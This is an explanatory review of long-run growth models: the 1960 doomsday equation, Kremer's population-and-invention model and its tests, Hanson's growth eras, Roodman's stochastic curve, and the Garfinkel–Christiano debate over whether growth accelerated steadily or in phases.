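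Writers disagree about whether the rest was a joke too. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* called the equations "earnest and scholarly" when the paper came out. In *Science* in 2026, Birchenall reviewed the paper's successes and its final failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that Birchenall overlooked its tongue-in-cheek nature. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster, and says that von Foerster meant to mock the idea of a fixed population model and to urge people to limit their numbers before nature did. Kremer had also supposed that the date was a joke.

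The wording of the 1960 paper supports Rocha on the date. The subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and on the last page von Foerster and colleagues call for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would halve the birth rate and bring families down to just over two children. But they also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding a growing population for at least three more generations. They meant that conclusion seriously, and it has held up so far.

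The birth rate has since fallen by about the amount they asked for. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that yearly births per thousand people dropped from 32 to 16, and children per woman from five to 2.2. No worldwide mechanism caused this, though some governments did limit births, most famously China's with its one-child policy.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster and colleagues chose their equation because it seemed plausible and fitted the data. In 1993 Kremer derived nearly the same equation from economic assumptions. Kremer's model has three parts.

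Output comes from technology, land and people:

Y = A × Z^α × N^(1−α)

As in the English estimates, A is technology, Z is a fixed amount of land and α measures the importance of land. If Z is set at 1, income per person is

y = A ÷ N^α

Next comes Malthus. Whenever income rises above some level s, population grows until income is back at s. Setting y equal to s gives the number of people that a given technology can support:

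N = (A ÷ s)^(1/α)

Kremer considered one third a generous estimate for α. With that value, a 10 per cent improvement in technology supports 33 per cent more people, since 1.1³ is 1.33.

The last part concerns invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. Anyone can use an invention without using it up, so everybody benefits from all of them. If g stands for the inventiveness of one person,

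growth rate of A = g × N

Because N depends on A raised to the power 1/α, population grows 1/α times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Therefore

growth rate of N = (g ÷ α) × N

A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so its growth is hyperbolic. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, population would have grown exponentially.

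One step in this argument looks doubtful after Philippon's results. Kremer's equation for invention supposes that each new idea raises technology by a percentage, while Philippon found that twentieth-century productivity rose by constant amounts. Kremer also worked through a more general equation proposed by the economist Charles Jones:

yearly gain in A = g × N^ψ × A^φ

The exponent φ has the same meaning as in Philippon's test, and ψ measures how strongly invention depends on the number of people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to N raised to the power ψ − α(1 − φ). If every invention adds a fixed amount (φ = 0) and inventions are proportional to people (ψ = 1), the power is two thirds, so the growth rate still rises with population, but less than proportionally. Growth can therefore accelerate even when each inventor adds only linear gains, as long as the number of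 inventors keeps rising.

Kremer calculates that φ would have to be about 4 for technology to have accelerated by itself, with population merely following. Each doubling of technology would then make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise nearly that much.

### Growth plotted against population

Kremer's first test uses the table of world population described earlier. He fitted a straight line relating the average growth rate in each of the table's 37 intervals to the population at the start of that interval. The line should slope upwards and pass through zero if the model is right, and be flat if population makes no difference to invention.

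In Kremer's fitted line, each additional billion people went with 0.52 percentage points of extra population growth a year. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, and the line accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. The 1960 formula also implies growth of 0.52 per cent a year for a world of one billion people, but this match is not independent confirmation, because both fits use much the same historical data. Extrapolating Kremer's slope from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion gives an infinite population after 1 ÷ (0.00524 × 3.02), or about 63 years, in 2023.

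Kremer varied the test in several ways:

| Data | Extra growth per additional billion people (percentage points a year) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 intervals | 0.52 | 92% |
| Only after 200 BC | 0.54 | 91% |
| Long intervals given more weight | 0.50 | 62% |
| Deevey's estimates | 0.52 | 98% |
| Clark's estimates | 0.50 | 82% |
| Durand's estimates | 0.82 | 98% |

The similar slopes are less impressive than they look because the recent intervals, with their large populations and fast growth, largely determine the fitted line. Population was below one billion until 1800. Giving long intervals more weight increases the influence of the distant past and reduces the share of variation explained by a third. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations data up to 2023 also weakens the link, because the newest observations combine the largest populations with falling growth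 rates.

Errors in the early population figures do not necessarily favour Kremer's model. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast. Random errors therefore make small populations appear to grow quickly, whereas the model predicts that they grow slowly. Kremer adds that McEvedy and Jones, if they had any theory in mind, expected population to jump after great inventions and then level off. These arguments do not cover the figures before 10,000 BC, because Deevey's assumptions built some acceleration into them.

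Kremer's search for breaks is the most relevant test of whether progress was steady or punctuated. The full series has no significant break at 1800. If the series stops in 1960, before growth slowed, a break appears at 1800, and Kremer grants that inventiveness per person may have risen then. There may also be a break at 200 BC, though the sources change there from archaeology to censuses. Kremer still preferred a continuous acceleration, and complained that theories with a sudden take-off treat most of history as stagnation despite the wheel, the plough and the compass. Ben Garfinkel has since disputed how much the regressions prove, and Roodman has refined the model by adding random shocks.

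Single regions fit the model less well. China's own population accounts for only 30 per cent of the variation in its growth between 200 BC and 1975. Between the Song and the late Qing, the Chinese population multiplied without any measurable gain in productivity. Kremer replies that techniques spread between countries, so a country's progress depends more on the world's inventors than on its own; Belgium is rich because it can use what others have invented. He adds that inventiveness per person varies with income and government, and he expects such differences to average out over very long periods. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that the model predicts little about any one country or century.

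### Five regions cut off by the sea

A fairer test compares places that could not borrow from one another. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded several land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Kremer reasoned that the regions began with similar techniques and that larger ones held more people, so the larger ones should have been ahead in technology by 1500, after Columbus had renewed contact.

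The regions' levels of technology followed the predicted order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, where foragers used boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, polished stone tools or tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

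Kremer also calculated the population density that the model predicts for each region. He chose the rate of invention that made the prediction match the Old World's density, then used the same rate for the other regions. The last figure in the table, for Flinders Island, comes from the same formula.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
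| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | 0.031 |

The prediction that small regions should hardly have progressed fits Australia and Tasmania well, but the prediction for the Americas is more than six times too low. The rate of invention needed to fit the Old World is also about six times the rate implied by Kremer's regression. Kremer attributes these mismatches to uncertain starting populations, differences in land quality and the slow spread of techniques within regions.

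If technology had nothing to do with population, Kremer points out, four regions would fall into this exact order by luck only once in 24 times, and five regions once in 120. Those odds assume that the regions are independent and that every order is equally likely, and neither is true. Tasmania and Flinders Island were both once part of Australia and were settled by the same people. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals worth domesticating, more climates, and more places where farming might begin. Any of these could put the Old World first and Tasmania last even if the number of inventors made no difference. People in the Americas also had less time than people in the Old World to learn about their plants and animals.

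Flinders Island is the weakest of the five cases. At the model's starting density, its 680 square kilometres would have held about twenty people. A group that small can die out after a few accidents or several male births in a row, whatever its technology. Without Flinders Island, four regions remain, and most of the evidence is the contrast between farming continents and Australia, which is consistent with Kremer's model and with several others.

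### Tasmania and the loss of skills

Tasmanians seem to have lost techniques as well as failing to gain them. Archaeologists find bone tools in older layers but none from about the last 3,500 years. Kremer's equation for invention cannot produce such a loss, since g × N is never negative. He says small populations could regress if the model included forgetting, but he thinks this is unimportant for the world as a whole.

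The anthropologist Joseph Henrich supplied a mechanism in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount d, which is larger for harder skills. Luck and talent vary, by an amount v, so a few learners do better than their teacher. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

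v × (0.577 + ln N) − d

where N is the number of learners. In a large group somebody is nearly always good enough to replace the master. Below a critical size, the average declines:

critical N = e^(d/v − 0.577)

Keeping a skill going takes about 83 learners if its d/v is 5, and nearly 1,700 if its d/v is 8. Simple skills therefore survive in groups that lose difficult ones. Henrich argued that the rising sea cut a few thousand Tasmanians off from a much larger pool of Australian learners, and that they gradually lost their harder techniques. The model of Kolodny and colleagues makes the same prediction.

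Dwight Read, another anthropologist, answered in 2006 that Tasmanian tools were adequate for Tasmanian conditions. Foragers tend to make elaborate equipment where a failed hunt is dangerous, as in the Arctic, and simpler equipment where food is easier to find. People who give up a tool they no longer need have lost nothing of value. The timing is also a problem for Henrich's explanation, since bone tools stayed in use for thousands of years after the sea rose. It is also uncertain which techniques the Tasmanians lacked. Kremer, following Jared Diamond, includes fire-making, but Beth Gott argued in 2002 that European visitors' failure to see Tasmanians lighting fires does not show that Tasmanians could not light them.

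Comparisons between many societies have not settled the matter. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, replied that studies of mainland foragers mostly find no such link and that Henrich's assumption that people copy the most skilled person is unrealistic. Islands may differ from mainlands because foragers on a continent can learn from their neighbours, so the size of any one group is a poor measure of how many people share ideas. If so, both findings could be right, but the relevant population is hard to count, and nobody has counted it for Tasmania.

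### Density and income

Besides its account of invention, Kremer's model has a Malthusian part, which the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011). If Malthus was right, a country with better technology or better land should have had more people per square kilometre but no higher income per person. They measured technology by the time since a country's inhabitants took up farming. Comparing countries in AD 1, 1000 and 1500, they found that those with an earlier start in farming or more fertile land tended to have denser populations but not significantly higher income per person, as Malthus would predict.

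The result on density is stronger than the result on income. Incomes around 1500 are available for only about thirty countries, and they come from Maddison, who relied on an assumed level of subsistence that tends to hide differences between rich and poor places. The population figures are better but still rough; the economic historian Timothy Guinnane has warned that many of the country estimates in McEvedy and Jones's atlas have little evidence behind them. The test also covers only the effects of better techniques. Ashraf and Galor's findings cannot confirm that more people meant more inventions, because density and income would show the same pattern if inventions arose independently of population.

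### Why the pattern ended

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology. In a fuller version, people must become somewhat better off before more of their children survive. Each time invention speeds up, population must grow faster to keep pace, which requires a higher income. Income therefore rises slowly for centuries, long before the economy becomes modern.

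This pattern can continue only while population can grow fast enough to keep up with technology. On Kremer's slope, a world of 3.8 billion people, the population in the early 1970s, should grow by 2 per cent a year, which is about the fastest that world population has ever grown. Beyond such a point, technology improves faster than population can grow, and income per person rises quickly. Richer people then have fewer children. Kremer lists reasons that economists have offered: parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, women's earnings rise relative to men's, parents pay for longer schooling, and families change how the generations support each other. Once births fall with income, each improvement in technology slows population growth further. Kremer's model therefore predicts that the pattern will end, which the 1960 formula did not.

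The agreement in timing is partly luck. Much of the extraordinary growth of the 1950s and 1960s came from medicine and sanitation, which cut death rates in poor countries before birth rates fell. This is one reason population ran ahead of the formula until 1990. Without this effect, the slowdown would have begun from a lower peak. Hart notes that population took 48 years to rise from two to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion. Forecasters now expect it to peak at about 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

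What happens to invention when population stops growing depends on φ. In Jones's equation with φ below 1, technology settles down to a growth rate of

ψ × n ÷ (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of population. Kremer picked values, ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4, that reconcile the long record with modern growth of 2 per cent a year in technology and 1 per cent in population. With these, technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run, and its growth rate drifts towards zero if population levels off. If φ is 1, a constant population keeps technology growing at a constant percentage. Philippon's value of zero would mean constant yearly gains from a constant number of inventors. The long population record cannot decide between these cases, because a range of values for ψ and φ fits it equally well.

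In an April 2019 essay, also released on the SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the doubling time of the world economy shrank for thousands of years, on a trend that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking. He thinks output had always turned into food, food into people and people into inventions, and that this loop broke when greater wealth no longer led families to have more children. Industry could still turn money into tractors, but "tractors can't invent things". He adds that artificial intelligence might close the loop again, since money could then buy researchers directly. He credits the main ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and labels the essay very speculative.

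The essay's account of the broken loop is close to Kremer's argument and is stronger than its claim of a sharp turn in 1960. Alexander's chart spaces its points by the number of years before 2020, on a scale where the last few decades take up as much room as several earlier centuries. When a reader replotted the figures counting back from 2050 or 2100, the recent points bunched together and a straight line nearly passed through them. The chart also leaves out periods when the economy shrank. The number of inventors kept growing after 1960, because universities and companies were turning a rising share of the population into researchers. Alexander grants this, but argues that good ideas were becoming harder to find at the same time.

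## One accelerating curve or three growth eras

Kremer and Alexander both described the long record as one accelerating trend that ended in the twentieth century. The same figures also fit a different history, in which growth was steady within each of three eras and changed pace between them. Robin Hanson modelled that history mathematically around 2000. Twenty years later David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the most careful version of the accelerating curve. Hanson and Roodman both used world product instead of population, because output has far outgrown population over the last two centuries.

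### Hanson's growth eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until 2000, Hanson (1998) started from De Long's series of world product. He replaced its oldest figures, which came from Deevey, with estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave 54 data points.

The simplest version of the model adds up several exponentials, each representing a kind of economy that doubles at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy can be too small to notice for a long time, until it outgrows the others and determines the overall growth rate. Hanson needed four terms to fit the data well this way, and the third, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious era. It seems to be needed only because a plain sum switches too abruptly from farming to industry.

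| Growth era | Doubling time in the sum of four terms | Doubling time in the blend of three |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

To get rid of the puzzling term, Hanson blended the eras instead of adding them. If x is what the old economy would produce and y what the new one would, total output is

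C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The parameter a sets how sharp the change is. At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. When a is very large, the total is the larger of the two, so growth switches at once. As a falls towards zero, the change takes longer. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two eras' rates, with weight y^a ÷ (x^a + y^a) on the new era's rate.

Hanson estimates that *a* was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson finds the high value plausible because farmers and foragers competed for the same land. The low value suggests that farming and industry helped each other, with better farming freeing workers for industry and industry improving farming.

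In each change, the new era's weight climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in ln 81 ÷ (a × the difference between the two growth rates). With Hanson's figures, this takes about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry. Under a plain sum with the same doubling times, the industrial change would have taken 40 years. The next table gives the growth of world product that the blend implies.

| Year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
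|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.13% | 540 years |
| 1600 | 0.22% | 310 years |
| 1700 | 0.47% | 150 years |
| 1800 | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 2.5% | 27 years |
| 2000 | 5.0% | 14 years |

The growth rate roughly doubles every century for five hundred years. Taken alone, these figures look like a smooth acceleration, although they come from a model with three fixed growth rates. In this version, the industrial economy does not outweigh the old one until 2020. Hanson therefore warns against reading the "old" part literally as farming, since it would have to include most of what people produced outside farming by 2000.

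Hanson cites science as evidence that something was already growing at the new pace. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. Hanson calls this a weak hint that the new era is one of specialists sharing knowledge through networks, whereas earlier techniques had spread from place to place with seeds and tools.

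### How good Hanson's fit is

Hanson's sum of four exponentials misses the data by 1.8 per cent on average, and his blend misses by 1.7 per cent. The difference between the two is not meaningful, because the ancient figures are uncertain by far more than that. The best single hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, misses by 10 per cent. But the comparison favours Hanson's models, which each have eight adjustable numbers, against two or three for a hyperbola. The hyperbola also made no allowance for shocks, so every plague and recovery counted against it.

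For a fairer test, Hanson fitted the models only to figures up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in world product by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold rise, while the blend forecast only a 22-fold rise. The blend's industrial doubling time of 6.4 years was almost exactly right, but it put the changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models predict growth rates more reliably than the dates of changeovers.

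Since then, the blend has erred in the other direction. It implies growth of about 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to multiply world product by 2.7, but by Roodman's figures world product only doubled. Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new goods. If that allowance continued at the same pace, it would raise the actual increase to about 2.3-fold, closing only part of the gap.

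The estimates also changed between versions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short summary from June 1998, gave a doubling time of 15 years for the current era, as in the sum of four terms. In the May 2000 text, Hanson prefers the blend, which gives 6.3 years. An abstract that seems to belong to the last revision adds that each era multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. It also shortens Hanson's guess at the doubling time of a future era from weeks to days.

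### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Kremer's regressions attached a separate error to each growth rate, as though a bad century had no effect on the next one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a model in which shocks carry forward. In simplified form it is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + shock

Y is world product. The term s × Y^B represents reinvestment, the part of its output that a society puts into whatever makes it productive, including tools, people, skills and above all ideas. The constant s sets the scale of reinvestment, and B sets how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. The term δ is a steady rate of loss or gain that does not depend on size, such as the forgetting of skills. In the data going back to one million BC, it is a loss of 0.004 per cent a year. Roodman notes that this is far too slow for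 the wear on buildings or the loss of skills, but could be right if the productive stock that matters in the long run is ideas.

B is zero for exponential growth and one for the simple hyperbola. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without δ and the shocks, each doubling of world product multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the one before. The series 1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + … adds up to just over three, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that just over three would take at the present pace.

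Roodman modeled the shocks with mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, in which small random changes arrive continuously and each one alters the starting point for the next. This suits unevenly spaced data, and the first two figures in the series are 5,000 years apart while the last two are nine years apart. To keep the equation solvable, Roodman made the shocks, in percentage terms, grow in proportion to Y^(B/2), where Y is output. A doubling that takes five thousand years is therefore about as unpredictable as one that takes twenty. Roodman concedes that this fixed link between shocks and output may make history look more or less random than it was.

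In tests on artificial histories with a known B, the method estimated B with a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. On the real data, the answer depends on which figures are used.

| Data | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure a decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| From one million BC, one figure a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
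| From one million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

Roodman prefers one figure a decade because yearly figures include recessions and recoveries, which pull the estimate down. Starting in 10,000 BC leaves out the time before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. The estimates differ by more than their standard errors suggest, but all are well above zero. Cutting the oldest figures to 37 per cent of their value, and later ones by progressively less, gives an estimate of 0.49, and raising them in the same way gives 0.62.

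For the figures before 10,000 BC, Roodman went back to Deevey, because Hanson's replacements looked no better. Hanson's figure of ten thousand people two million years ago comes from genetic evidence about how many individuals were ancestors of people alive today, and many more may have been living at the time. His figure of half a million came from a 1984 article by Kenneth Weiss, which multiplies 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. The product is 9.7 million, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the article contained a mistake.

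### Where the curve fits and where it fails

From 10,000 BC onwards the curve fits well. Roodman ran the fitted model forward ten thousand times from the first data point, and actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In a smaller set of twenty runs, one economy takes off before 3000 BC, while others have still not taken off by AD 5000. The median date of take-off to infinity, starting from 10,000 BC, is 1527. Chance alone can therefore move an industrial revolution by thousands of years in this model.

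The curve does badly on the million-year series. Starting from one million BC, 98 per cent of simulated histories never take off, because steady losses outweigh growth. Either humanity was extraordinarily lucky or the model is incomplete, and Roodman thinks the second explanation is surely true in part. The model has one variable, so it cannot represent the Malthusian balance between population and income that kept early societies from exploding or dying out.

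The Industrial Revolution is the harder test. To see whether earlier history pointed towards it, Roodman fitted the model only to figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Roodman notes that a result that far from the middle, high or low, should occur about one time in ten, so it would mean little by itself. But the figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then includes the growth before them. If the model were right, the chance of three results in a row above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand from any given starting date. Such a run could have started at any of twelve of the fourteen dates tested, so the chance of seeing one somewhere is nearer one in a hundred.

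All four figures since 1990 are low. On a curve of this kind, the growth rate equals 1 ÷ (B × years left before the end date). The fitted end date is 2047, so world product should have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Actual growth had averaged 3.7 per cent since 2000. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the curve implies.

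### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (September 2020) examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but doubts whether it had been speeding up before then, as Kremer's theory requires. The alternative, which he calls a phase transition, is that growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries.

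The data are the first difficulty. A data note for What We Owe the Future calls the method behind all six of the main population datasets "educated guess-work", and Garfinkel thinks that the figures before modern times can support almost no inference about growth rates. He tried anyway, fitting

growth rate = a × P^b

to population, P, from 10,000 BC and adding later figures one at a time. Until about 1750 the exponent b was not significantly above zero, which is the value for exponential growth, and it was significantly below one. With figures up to 1700, the range of plausible values ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, b did come out above zero, but mainly because of a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, which covers the first adoption of farming, the acceleration disappeared again until about the Industrial Revolution.

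Fitting the whole series cannot show whether growth accelerated continuously, because a single jump also produces a positive exponent. Garfinkel gives the example of an economy with no growth before 1700 and 2 per cent a year afterwards. A regression on its full history would find b significantly above zero, although growth did not accelerate before the jump. This is a strong objection to how people have used Kremer's regression, and it applies equally to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, which comes from data that run to 2019.

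The figures for the period before 1700 don't show an acceleration, but they don't rule one out. An exponent of 0.4 lies inside Garfinkel's range, and it would mean that growth becomes two and a half times as fast whenever population rises tenfold. Garfinkel also cites the regional booms in the radiocarbon record, but gives about a one in three chance that they don't help decide which account is right.

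### Replies about the exponent and the errors

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of b. Rejecting b = 1 rejects only one particular speed of acceleration. With any b above zero, growth speeds up with size and the formula goes to infinity in finite time, so the important question is whether b is zero or greater than zero. Garfinkel accepted this. He had started by testing b = 1 and later changed parts of the document, and he agreed that the mixture could mislead.

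Roodman also objected that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had stated an error model. Anyone can write y = f(t) + e, where f is any curve and e is the difference between the curve and the data. Without assumptions about e, any curve is consistent with any population history. A proper test assumes that the errors are independent and average zero, then checks whether they are. If a curve goes flat after 1950 while population keeps rising, the errors after 1950 will all be positive, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Kremer made such checks, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had been too hard on him.

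Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would confirm the hypothesis, and proposed a rule. If the data were accurate, a fit from 5000 BC to 1700 with realistic noise should give an exponent not significantly below 0.5. The range he had already reported ends at almost exactly 0.5, so the hypothesis is borderline by this rule. He added that, because the data are so poor, he would not give much weight to any result that depended on the choice of error model.

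Roodman also partly conceded the main point. He had built randomness into the curve partly to test whether the great accelerations could be noise around one trend, and within his model they could not. He called it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of the episodes are over.

Roodman objected that the rival account, a sum of exponentials, lacked a theory. Taken literally, he said, it means that the seeds of every revolution were already present in the Stone Age and needed only time to become visible. The arithmetic supports his objection. An industrial sector that doubles every 15 years and dominates from 1903 would have been smaller by a factor of 10^239 in 10,000 BC, which is too small to exist. Hanson had suggested that a new era cannot begin until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.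 The chance of discovering it might also rise with the scale of the economy. But this idea is not part of the equations that Hanson fitted, and it brings back Kremer's link between size and invention.

### Noise, overtaking and the cost of extra parameters

Paul Christiano, who wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel, was inclined to accept that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are nearly useless. Calculating growth rates from Kremer's table shows why. Population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.058 per cent from AD 1 to 1300, which looks like an acceleration. But if the true figure for AD 1 were 50 per cent higher, 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates would be 0.042 and 0.027 per cent, and growth would have slowed.

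Christiano argued that losing the data for these centuries removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration, but also some of the main evidence against it. That leaves the obvious acceleration over longer periods and our prior beliefs.

He thought the single curve should start as the favourite because it has fewer parameters. If each parameter could take ten distinguishable values, Roodman's model, with four parameters, would have ten thousand possible versions, and Hanson's, with eight, would have a hundred million. If the two models start out equally probable, each version of Hanson's starts with one ten-thousandth of the probability of a version of Roodman's, so it has to fit the data ten thousand times better to catch up. Another commenter found this only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of how industries and other systems grow could easily outweigh a difference in simplicity.

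Christiano also said that people take three exponentials seriously only because of a folk belief in two great revolutions, and that Garfinkel could not rely on this belief while dismissing the population estimates as folklore. Garfinkel thought this was a fair point. His sympathy for sudden changes did come from the accounts of economic historians, which draw on much more evidence than estimates of world output do but disagree about a lot.

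Christiano gave two ways that growth could appear to come in episodes without any change in the underlying process. One is noise. He had fitted curves to the output of continuous but random growth models, and single runs looked much like the regional series in Garfinkel's document. Joining two unrelated exponentials seems to fit such a run well, even though nothing changed at the join. He was also suspicious because the break came at a different date, with a different explanation, in each region. Garfinkel replied that the studies usually named the same trigger, the start of intensive farming, but admitted that researchers might be identifying "intensive" farming by the growth that followed it.

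The other explanation is that a fast-growing group overtakes the rest. For example, a region that starts with 1 per cent of world output and grows by 1 per cent a year would eventually produce more than the rest of the world if the rest grew by 0.05 per cent a year.

| Years later | Region's share of world output | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.06% |
| 200 | 6% | 0.11% |
| 400 | 31% | 0.35% |
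| 600 | 75% | 0.76% |
| 800 | 95% | 0.96% |

The world growth rate rises sixteenfold, with most of the rise coming within four centuries, even though the region and the rest of the world each grow at a constant rate. Hanson's plain sum of exponentials uses the same arithmetic. On this point, the two camps disagree less about the equation than about whether such regions are rare or common.

The data improve after 1500, and Christiano thought the three-era account failed badly there, because growth rises century after century instead of jumping from one level to another. Hanson's blend can fit this pattern but needs an extra parameter for each transition. Garfinkel replied that a phase transition could easily take several hundred years and proceed irregularly, because new techniques spread unevenly. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas caused much of the population growth after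 1500. He considered this a lucky accident that hides what the normal pattern would have been, although he granted that it could also be seen as a result of better ships.

The dispute is partly about how to count time. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1300, and nearly seven times between 1820 and 2019. If an acceleration is about equally likely in every year, the eleven thousand years before 1300 provide almost all the evidence. If it is about equally likely in every doubling, as Christiano thinks, the two centuries after 1820 provide about as much evidence as those eleven thousand years. Counting by doublings also makes the steady growth of recent decades a serious problem for the single curve. Christiano accepted that this growth is at the edge of what the curve allows, but pointed out that Hanson's model does not predict it either.

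### Whether the eras had different causes

In a later addendum, Garfinkel gave positive reasons for believing in a phase transition. Nearly all the historians he had read, including Mokyr and Allen, favour one. The Industrial Revolution was also very local. China had about thirty times Britain's population and comparable techniques, yet seems to have made negligible technical progress in the same period, which is odd if invention depends mainly on the number of people. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so bad institutions can hold growth far below its potential. Similar obstacles might once have held back every country.

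Garfinkel also thinks growth had different sources in each era. Among foragers it may have depended largely on human evolution. Farmers gained by clearing land, spreading crops and accumulating draught animals, which people who keep moving cannot do. Industrial economies rely on research and fossil fuels. Kremer's theory leaves all this out. Taken to an extreme, Garfinkel says, it implies that a world of foragers as populous as today's would soon innovate faster than we do.

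Roodman objected that economists' "technology" already includes institutions and culture, and that these might also improve faster when more societies try different arrangements and copy one another. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way ideas do.

Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, education and law. Christiano objected on logical grounds that if all seven affect growth and each changes in its own time, growth accelerates gradually, and that a jump needs a reason for them to change together. Garfinkel said that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason, and offered Allen's account of wages and coal in Britain as an example of a chain reaction set off by growing trade. He admitted that accounts of this kind never quite satisfy him. Christiano replied that if trade had already sped up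 growth before any tipping point, that earlier acceleration was what he wanted to be able to forecast.

They differed in the same way over China. Garfinkel quoted historians who see China's eighteenth-century growth as an expansion onto poorer land with few new techniques, and heading for decline. Christiano did not dispute this description, but he thought China would have had a good chance of innovating and growing rapidly again within about five hundred years, which is how long random variation can last in a model like Roodman's. Even if historians can explain such a decline in detail, it could therefore still count as random variation in a model covering ten thousand years.

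By the end of the debate, Garfinkel claimed only that a phase transition was at least comparably plausible to a noisy hyperbola. Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the debate in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes. His best guess was that the record is a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but he was far from confident and thought perfect information might show a mixture of smooth acceleration and distinct eras. Karnofsky had already used Roodman's curve in his own essays, so he was not a neutral judge, but "ambiguous" is a fair description. There is only weak evidence for either accelerating or constant growth between the first farmers and about 1500.

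### What would tell the models apart

The models differ most between the spread of farming and about 1500. The three-era model implies a constant growth rate in that period, and Roodman's curve implies a rising one. Assuming unchanged income per person and no shocks, both can be made to pass through McEvedy and Jones's 27 million people in 2000 BC and Kremer's 360 million in 1300. Constant growth then gives 130 million people in AD 1, and an accelerating curve with B = 0.55 gives 83 million. Kremer's table has 170 million, which is higher than both but closer to the constant-growth figure.

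The comparison counts against the accelerating curve only if its end points are sound. Biraben's estimates of world population in 2000 BC go as high as 100 million, and with that starting figure the comparison no longer holds. A single date is also a poor test, because the Roman and Han Chinese empires were both flourishing in AD 1. A proper test would need world population estimates for several dates between 3000 BC and AD 1500, with errors well below the gap of about 50 per cent between the two curves.

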